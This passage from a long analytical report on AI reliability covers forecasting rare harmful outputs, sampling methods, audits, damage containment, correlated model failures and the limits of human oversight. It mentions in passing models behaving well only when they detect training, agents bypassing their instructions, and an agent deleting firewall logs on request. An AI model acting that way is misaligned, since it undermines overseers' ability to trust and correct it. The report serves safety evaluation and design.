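Each tenfold increase in use adds about 0.29 to the score. The agent looks safe in the test, but the forecast implies that after 100,000 inputs it will probably have received one on which it fails about 2% of the time.

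Jones and colleagues tested the method on four of Anthropic's models, mainly by measuring how likely each was to give harmful information it should withhold. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among up to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the actual risk. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk, which is the less safe error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the scores.

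The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Larger tests improved the forecasts. When the method used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, it came within a factor of ten for 86% of the harmful-information forecasts.

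These tests mostly used the probability of one specific text, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled each query at least 100 times and counted the harmful answers. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would choose an unsafe action.

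The worst single input may matter less to a company whose agent handles each alert once. Jones and colleagues also forecast the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure across all *n* inputs:

**Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

If each of 100,000 alerts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is negligible, but the aggregate risk is 63%. A company that looked only for especially dangerous alerts would find none.

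### Cheaper elicitation probabilities

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs for each input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced that number with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, samples answers from the altered model, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered one. It matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

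Their results show why one answer per question is a poor safety test. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions on a single try, but with 10,000 tries per question it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Ordinary rewording also changed the risk. For one question, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised another model's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Two engineers who describe the same outage differently might therefore face very different risks.

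Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded questions to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so many of the remaining questions must have been close copies of ones they had already measured. Their method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which most customers of a commercial model lack, and uses another AI to identify harmful answers.

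In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once with the original model instead of building an altered one. They pause at intervals and move more of the sampling towards partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure. The same idea might suit agents, whose failures often develop over many steps, if testers could tell early which runs were going wrong.

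### When fixing the failures works

Developers usually fix the failures they find, but how much this helps depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Suppose one system has ten kinds, each occurring in 1 of 10,000 cases, and another has ten thousand kinds, each occurring in 1 of 10 million. Both systems fail in 1 of 1,000 cases. If developers fix every kind they see in each system's first 100,000 cases, they can expect to remove almost all of the first system's failures but only about 1% of the second's.

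| | Ten kinds | Ten thousand kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in 100,000 cases | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds seen | Almost certainly all ten | About 100 (1%) |
| Failure rate after the fixes | Close to zero | About 1 in 1,010 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Probably none | About 99 |

The second team has made ten times as many repairs but achieved almost nothing. It would need about seven million cases to see half the kinds of failure. Our company would take nearly 700 years to handle that many alerts, but a vendor with 1,000 such customers could do it in eight months.

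Developers can tell which situation they are in from the last row of the table. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds that have appeared only once:

**Chance that the next case shows an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases**

This gives a failure rate after the fixes of 99 ÷ 100,000, or about 1 in 1,010, for the second system and roughly zero for the first. If most failures look familiar, the team has probably found most of the danger, but many more failures remain undiscovered if almost every one is new.

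Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many insect species they have missed in a rainforest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing and checked it against more than eight months of automated tests on six programs. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the testing tool favoured inputs that resembled its earlier discoveries. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the estimate as a measure of the risk left after testing.

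The estimate depends on how people sort failures into kinds. An engineer who describes every incident in detail may decide that each one is unique, while another may file them all under "misread the alert". For deciding whether repairs will work, the most useful definition of a kind is a set of failures that one fix would remove. For example, requiring the agent to confirm that a second copy exists before deleting anything could prevent thousands of different accidents.

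The case for searching is strongest where failures share causes. In the maths problems that Kim and colleagues tested, a single number was often behind more than 80% of a model's errors. That is encouraging, but each problem had only a few features that could vary. A server outage can involve any combination of software versions, traffic, recent changes and misleading logs, and nobody has shown that an agent's severe errors in outages share causes to the same degree.

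The Good–Turing estimate also leaves out severity, so a trivial new kind of failure counts as much as a disastrous one.

### Finding failures after release

The search can continue once a system is in use. The simplest method is for experts to recheck a random sample of its decisions. Suppose they check 100 a week and 1 in 10,000 decisions is a severe failure. They will take 100 weeks on average, nearly two years, to find the first one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, they need to keep checking for 300 weeks, or nearly six years.

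Meanwhile, a vendor whose 1,000 customers each handle 10,000 alerts a year would have about 19 such failures a week, or roughly 1,900 for each one the audit found. After a year of samples with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 1 in 1,700. Random audits can catch a large rise in the failure rate, but they are slow to discover rare kinds of failure.

*Risk-weighted audits* put more effort into checking the decisions that are more likely to be failures. Suppose a simple warning score, based on whether the agent tried to delete data or changed its decision, flags 2% of decisions, and these contain 80% of the severe failures. A flagged decision then has a 1 in 250 chance of being a severe failure. If the experts check 80 flagged decisions and 20 others each week, they should find a severe failure about every three weeks.

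The importance-sampling formula converts these results into an overall failure rate. It gives each failure among the flagged decisions a weight of 0.02 ÷ 0.8, or 0.025, and each failure among the others a weight of 0.98 ÷ 0.2, or 4.9. The audit quickly finds the kinds of failure the company has thought of. It includes the 20 unflagged decisions to find failures that the warning score misses, but at this rate finding one would take about 47 years on average.

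Auditors can also use earlier results to choose what to test next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested this on a simulated AI system with deliberately weakened performance. Auditors who adjusted their sampling after each result found the weak areas far more often than those who fixed their plan in advance. The statistical guarantees hold even if the auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment. But the paper warns that people may mistake passing such an audit for proof that the system is robust.

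Incident reports can reveal a failure in any decision, not only those sampled for an audit. If customers noticed and reported 5% of severe failures, the vendor would receive about one report a week, whereas the random audit would find one failure every two years. Customers will report a wiped database within minutes, and a robotaxi company must report certain crashes to the US government, but nobody reports a silent failure. Audits are most valuable for detecting silent failures, even though they find few of them.

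### When real use differs from the tests

All these estimates assume that the tests resemble real use, or that testers know how the two differ. Jones and colleagues drew their test and "future" queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the source changes. Real users try new things, and hostile ones look for inputs that the developer missed. Wu and Hilton also raised the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training.

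Simulators have a similar weakness, since the failures found in them often do not occur in the real world (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* presents a method that runs many simulated tests and a few real ones, learns where the simulator's failure predictions are misleading, and uses the corrected predictions to choose the next real tests. This makes better use of a small number of real tests but does not remove the need for them.

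In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real user messages labelled as toxic in a dataset. The unwanted behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. They forecast from 44 messages, fewer than Jones and colleagues used. At the amount of use where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth, the actual worst case was 5 to 246 times higher than forecast across all eleven models. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast.

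Their analysis traces the error to several causes. One is chance in which inputs the test includes. Another is that the scores may follow a curve, so a straight line gradually departs from them. For one model and a closely related measure, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages and too high with 25,000. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, even if it fits them well.

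Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst cases follow the forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. Their first attempts with the real messages improved the forecasts, but the resulting models replied mostly in asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of about three. The training needs examples of the kinds of input that will cause problems later, so it does not help with kinds that nobody anticipated.

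Schwarzer and Niekum show that a developer can allow for some differences between tests and real use. If high-risk inputs may be up to ten times as common in real use as in the test, the developer can make the forecast as if the system would receive ten times as many inputs. In the earlier table, the forecast for 10,000 inputs would rise from 1 in 180 to 1 in 49. But Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a test can match real use almost perfectly on average and still be wrong by any amount about the worst cases. No multiplier can correct for a dangerous kind of input that never appeared in the tests.

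## The case for limiting the damage of a wrong decision

Testing cannot rule out dangerous inputs that nobody has imagined, and an operating record cannot rule out failures too rare to be expected in the period it covers. Some engineers therefore assume that an AI system will eventually make a severe mistake, and design its surroundings so that the mistake does little harm, much as a fuse keeps a short circuit from starting a fire.

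Security agencies in five countries take this approach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations never to give AI agents broad access to critical systems and to use them only for low-risk tasks. It also advises organisations to expect surprises and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

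### How a failure becomes a loss

In symbols, the version of expected loss that Srivastava and Sah use is:

**Expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the failure rate, P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. A, which runs from 0 to 1, is the highest of three scores: how much the system decides alone, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. So a system still counts as highly automated if staff can override every decision but hear about failures a month later.

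Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with an invented lender that receives 1,000 credit applications a month. Its model fails on 3% of them under both arrangements.

| | High automation (A = 0.9) | Low automation (A = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Model failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that do harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful failures per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Loss at $50,000 each | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

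If the extra oversight costs $100,000 a month, the lender is still $950,000 better off. This result assumes that reviewers catch 85% of failures.

The three factors in the formula multiply, so halving any one of them halves the loss, and a firm should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. The formula alone therefore does not support Srivastava and Sah's conclusion that highly automated firms should move money from improving the model to controlling what it can do.

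A better argument for containment is that it requires less knowledge. A company may never be able to measure how often its agent fails severely, but it may be able to guarantee that no single failure costs more than a certain amount. Agent A makes one $2 million error a year on average. Suppose limits on its actions reduce the cost of such an error to $20,000. A's expected loss then falls from $2,040,000 a year to $60,000. Even if severe errors are ten times as common as the company thought, the expected loss is $240,000 a year, half of agent B's expected loss without limits.

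Limiting losses is especially valuable when their severity is heavy-tailed. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, capping each one at 100 times the minimum loss affects only 0.6% of events but removes 57% of the expected loss. With α = 3, the same cap removes almost none of it.

### Ordinary ways to limit damage

The most basic protection is to limit what the system is permitted to do. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. It could not have deleted them if it had only been able to install patches. Narrow permissions block every action that isn't permitted, including ones nobody foresaw, but the agent can still misuse the permissions it has, for instance by installing a faulty patch on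 every machine. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it. An agent that can only read cannot wipe a database, though it can still give an engineer a wrong diagnosis.

Caps on the size or number of actions limit how far an agent can repeat or enlarge a mistake. A rule that allows three restarts an hour would end the runaway repairs that Hochstein fears, even if the agent never detected that it was stuck. Knight Capital lost almost $10 million a minute on average, so a rule that halted trading after a $20 million loss would have taken effect in about two minutes. Caps do not stop a single small action with large consequences, such as deleting an encryption key, or errors that stay below the limit, such as a few wrong prescriptions each day.

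A delay before an irreversible step gives people time to notice a mistake. For example, a company might keep deleted files for seven days before erasing them. If the time people take to notice a mistaken deletion follows an exponential distribution with an average of two days, the delay saves 97% of wrongly deleted files. If the average is 90 days, it saves only 7%. Delays therefore work well only for failures that people notice quickly.

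Backups can make a permanent loss temporary if the agent cannot delete them and staff have practised restoring data from them. If one restoration in 20 fails, 5% of the losses remain permanent. A company that has never tried a restoration does not know its own failure rate, which could be much higher. Backups cannot undo the leak of a password or remove a dose a patient has swallowed, and if an agent has been corrupting records for months, the backups may contain the same errors.

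An independent safety check is a separate, simple program that can block a decision. A pharmacy's program might reject any renewal of a particular drug if the patient's kidney function is below a fixed level, whatever the AI recommends. The AI must not be able to switch the check off or change its result. A rule in an AI agent's instructions does not qualify, because agents sometimes bypass their instructions to reach a goal, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns.

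Such a check is also much easier to test than the agent. If it blocks 300 dangerous test commands without a miss, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it blocks at least 99% of commands like them. Showing with the same confidence that the agent issues such a command less than once in a million alerts would take three million alerts without one. But the check covers only the dangers its rules describe, and it may rely on the same wrong data as the AI. If the kidney result is a year out of date, both may approve the drug.

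When one of these limits stops the system, it needs a *safe state* in which to wait. A server agent can leave everything as it is and page an engineer, and a taxi can pull over. This prevents further harm but does not undo what has already happened. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) describes two older software methods for recovering from a failure. A program can save its state regularly and return to a saved state after a failure. In a *recovery block*, it also tests each result before accepting it and runs an alternative routine if the test fails.

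### When every copy fails at once

A $20,000 limit on each failure protects one company, but if 1,000 customers of the same vendor suffer that failure in one afternoon, the losses total $20 million. Copies of one model will probably all respond to the same misleading alert in the same way, whereas engineers' mistakes are mostly spread out because engineers differ in training and habits and are not all tired on the same night.

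Suppose two systems each run 1,000 copies, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. In the first system the copies fail independently, while in the second either all fail or none do.

| | Independent failures | All on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 failures | 1,000 failures |
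| Chance of a year without a failure | Almost zero | 69% |

If the vendor's staff can repair ten copies a day, they will almost never fall behind with the first system, but with the second, the last customer will wait 100 days for a repair.

Common-cause failure also makes the operating record weaker evidence of reliability. A year without failures gives the vendor 365,000 copy-days of experience, which would put the upper bound on the daily failure rate at about 1 in 122,000 if the copies failed independently. If they can only fail together, the year counts as only 365 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 1 in 122, the same as the vendor would get from observing one customer.

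Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, an essay submitted for a Cambridge risk prize, uses a standard formula for the spread. With *n* copies, a failure probability *p* and an average correlation *ρ* between their failures:

**Variance of the number of failures = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

A correlation of 0.01 is hard to detect between two copies, but across the 1,000 copies above it makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be if they failed independently.

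Hatmi argues that AI can make an organisation more accurate on average while making its worst periods worse, because employees who rely on one system make the same mistakes at the same time. In his simulation of a 200-person organisation, average errors fall by 38% and the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. Much of this result is built in by the assumption that the AI becomes less reliable in the same quarters in which a crisis strikes, so the figures are not evidence about real firms. Hatmi calls the simulation a stress test, not a forecast. He has firmer evidence in a real event from July 2024, when a single update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in 78 minutes.

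### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several companies would reduce this danger if they failed on different cases. *FinGREAT* (2026) compared 44 models at classifying 483 financial passages. Two of the best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, made 35 errors each, 27 of them on the same passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. If one had reviewed the other's answers, it would have had the right answer for only 8 of the 35 errors (23%). For all but two passages, however, at least one of the 44 models was right.

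Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among AI models that judge which of two answers is better. They converted the average correlation *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent judges:

**Effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but a mixed group of eleven models was slightly less accurate when voting than the three leading models alone.

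Using a model from another supplier does not reliably prevent the same mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), choosing a checking model from another family did not reduce the errors it shared with the model it was meant to complement. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

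Other comparisons are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of just 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although most of the other models were closely alike. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by different models shared 37–46% of their findings, compared with 52–62% for repeated reviews by one model. A company therefore needs to measure the overlap on its own work.

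Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern. Programming may be an exception. When Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. But failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a backup is most needed. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently.

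Even accurate correlations between pairs of models do not show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. All three could still be wrong together anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on maths problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% estimate is uncertain because it rests on 17 such problems.

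Human experts do not err independently either. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same missile-defence specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs had the same geometrical mistake.

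A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared.

### Staggered release and different backups

Vendors can reduce the number of copies that fail together by releasing updates in stages. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and a new version contains a flaw that causes a severe failure at every customer within a day. If the vendor releases the version to ten customers first and waits a day, ten suffer the failure instead of 1,000. The vendor must also keep the old version ready so that those ten can return to it.

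A staged release works best for flaws that show up quickly. If a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure at each customer each day, a week with ten customers has a 7% chance of revealing it. For a 95% chance, the vendor would have to wait about ten months. A staged release also misses a flaw that depends on a shared event, such as a change of date or an outage at a cloud provider, if the event comes after everyone has updated.

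Dividing customers between two different models limits the damage from such events. If each model fails on 1 day in 1,000, the average number of failures stays the same, but most bad days affect 500 customers instead of all 1,000. Both models would fail on the same day only once in a million days if their failures were independent, and about once in 2,000 days if the failures had a correlation of 0.5. Even the correlated rate is half the rate at which a single model would fail for every customer. In Hatmi's simulation, spreading a firm's AI systems across vendors also had a modest benefit, lowering worst-case losses by about 15%.

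For a single company, a fixed script or a team of engineers may be a better backup for an agent than a second language model. A script that returns servers to yesterday's configuration cannot diagnose anything, but it is unlikely to repeat the agent's misreading of an alert. Engineers can also serve as a backup if they are still in practice.

### The cost of holding back

The main objection is that limits can remove much of the value of automation. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year, each costing $5,000 a minute. If the agent has to wait ten minutes for approval before every repair, the delays cost $5 million a year, more than the $2 million that agent A's severe errors would have cost.

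Srivastava and Sah look for the level of automation that minimises the total of automation costs, oversight costs and expected losses. That level falls as failures become more severe, so a company should allow more freedom for some actions than for others. If only five of the 100 outages call for an irreversible step, requiring approval for those alone costs $250,000. IMDA similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, because continuous oversight of everything an agent does is impractical at scale. The Australian Signals Directorate's rule of using agents only for low-risk tasks is much stricter and would rule out many of the repairs companies want them for.

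The objection is stronger where stopping is dangerous. A taxi that brakes to a halt on a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. Suppose a safety monitor stops a car once every 10,000 miles, and one stop in 1,000 leads to an injury. The stops then cause one injury per ten million miles, about an eighth of the injury rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used. If the monitor instead stops the car every 1,000 miles, the stops alone cause more injuries per mile than human drivers do. A monitor is worth having only if it prevents more harm than its stops cause, so engineers have to measure its false alarms as well as its misses.

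In emergency care, an AI system can safely hand a case to a doctor only if one is free, because a patient with bleeding in the brain may get worse while waiting. Limiting the AI's actions helps even less when it wrongly clears an X-ray, because the harm comes from treatment that nobody starts. A hospital can recall patients whose symptoms persist or have a radiologist reread some of the X-rays, but it cannot make every missed tumour harmless, so it still needs to know how often the AI misses one.

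## Do human supervisors catch rare errors?

When a hospital has a radiologist reread the X-rays its AI has cleared, it relies on the radiologist to notice any tumour the AI missed. Many organisations that use AI agents also rely on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors that people catch, and there are good reasons to expect that share to fall as the AI improves.

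In the earlier example, an AI failed in 1 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who caught 90% of the failures reduced the rate of uncaught failures to 1 in 10,000. Suppose the vendor makes the AI ten times more reliable, and the reviewer, who now hardly ever sees a failure, catches only 40% of them. Uncaught failures then fall from 10 to 6 in 100,000 cases, so the patients' risk drops by only 40% even though the AI fails 90% less often.

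| AI's failure rate | Catch rate | Failures that take effect, per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 60% | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 10 |

The risk is greatest when the AI improves only slightly. If its failure rate halves, patients are worse off once the reviewer's catch rate drops below 80%. After a tenfold improvement, they are no worse off than before even if the reviewer catches nothing. These catch rates are invented, and the actual risk depends on how far real ones fall.

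### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and aircraft flight decks. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much of a job as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than in normal running, but they have had less practice.

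Supervising the system's decisions is also hard. The company installed the system because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether those decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Supervisors can miss an error because they stop paying attention, defer to the machine, lose track of the situation or lose the skill to judge it. These causes need different remedies. A break may help a radiologist who has stopped concentrating, but not one who trusts the AI over their own reading of the scan. An engineer who has just been woken by an outage may be highly skilled but still know nothing about it.

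### Attention fades when little happens

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She noted that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people detect failures in automation whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting failures if the reliability was constant, which the researchers attributed to complacency. This suggests that people supervising a steadily reliable AI may also miss its failures. Participants detected failures very efficiently under both conditions when monitoring was their only task, but on-call engineers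 and hospital doctors rarely have only one task.

Rarity also lowers detection. People searching images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same effect among people labelling images for AI. As targets became rarer, the labellers missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests they had become more willing to answer "nothing there" rather than less able to see the targets. In one experiment, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the images contained one.

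Pooling several people's answers usually reduced both kinds of error, but it increased misses in that 10% condition because a majority vote adds misses when each person misses more than half of the targets. For example, if three people each miss 55% of targets, and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 57%. If any one of them can stop the case, only 17% of targets get through, but false alarms increase. A hospital that adds a second or third reviewer to catch rare mistakes should therefore let any one reviewer stop a case.

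### Deferring to the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A radiologist who accepts a false "no tumour" result may be making both errors.

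The best-known experiment on medical images is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes its design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

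| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and the researchers chose which ones would be wrong. The figures therefore measure how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine, not how often a working product misleads them.

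In a newer experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI that got steadily worse. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on only 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture from a different recording than the one being played, as a further clue that something had broken.

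The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was wrong every time in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians caught 58% of its errors. Physicians who judged the recordings before seeing the AI's answer were more accurate before seeing it than after. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

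The first block is just as relevant to an AI that is usually right. The physicians would have scored 90% by accepting every answer, but they scored 81%, so they rejected correct answers in at least 8.5% of cases. If they did the same with an AI that erred once in 1,000 cases, they would add 85 mistakes for every one it made. People would probably defer more to an AI that good, but then they would also catch fewer of its errors.

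Other experiments found similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people compared pairs of faces with an AI's help, and their performance fell steeply in every experiment when the AI was wrong. However, those participants faced no consequences for mistakes, so a border guard might try harder.

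### Losing track of the situation

Bainbridge wrote that before automation, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no such preparation and must act on very little information. The machine may also have compensated for the problem, hiding it until it was out of control. Bainbridge concluded that the response must be automatic when a failure develops within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

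The supervisor of an AI agent has a similar problem, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps before anyone looks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how to present those steps. With an existing display that listed every step along with summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

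*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the finished output, and need to supervise agents while they run. That would help supervisors keep track of what an agent is doing, but they would again struggle to stay attentive during hours of watching an agent that is nearly always right.

### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge argued that physical skills and knowledge both fade without use, so an experienced operator may become inexperienced after years of monitoring. She reported concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

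Colonoscopy offers some of the first clinical evidence on whether AI has this effect. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and then used it only on randomly chosen days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

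The comparison was observational, and the two groups of patients differed somewhat in age and sex, but the drop remained after adjustment for such differences. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) includes a warning from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The decline was therefore in ordinary growths, and there were too few of the most dangerous findings to show whether doctors had become worse at spotting them.

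A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, also not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work.

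If so, the cause may be a habit of looking less carefully rather than a loss of skill. A doctor used to the AI drawing a box around each polyp may search less actively when it is off. This habit would still be dangerous during an AI outage, but it would be easier to reverse. Neither study measured whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes when it is on.

### Where people do catch errors

Human reviewers do much better in some settings. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, other radiologists caught 80.0%, and the language model GPT-4 caught 82.7%. If the senior radiologists and GPT-4 missed errors independently, together they would miss only about 2%. These errors were in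 the text, so a careful reader could spot them without interpreting a scan.

Human reviewers may also not share AI reviewers' particular difficulty with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of medical notes that differed by one planted error and had AI reviewers grade each note against the transcript of the consultation. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the AI reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. In an earlier planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other objective errors. This matters for silent failures because a note that omits an allergy may contain nothing that looks wrong.

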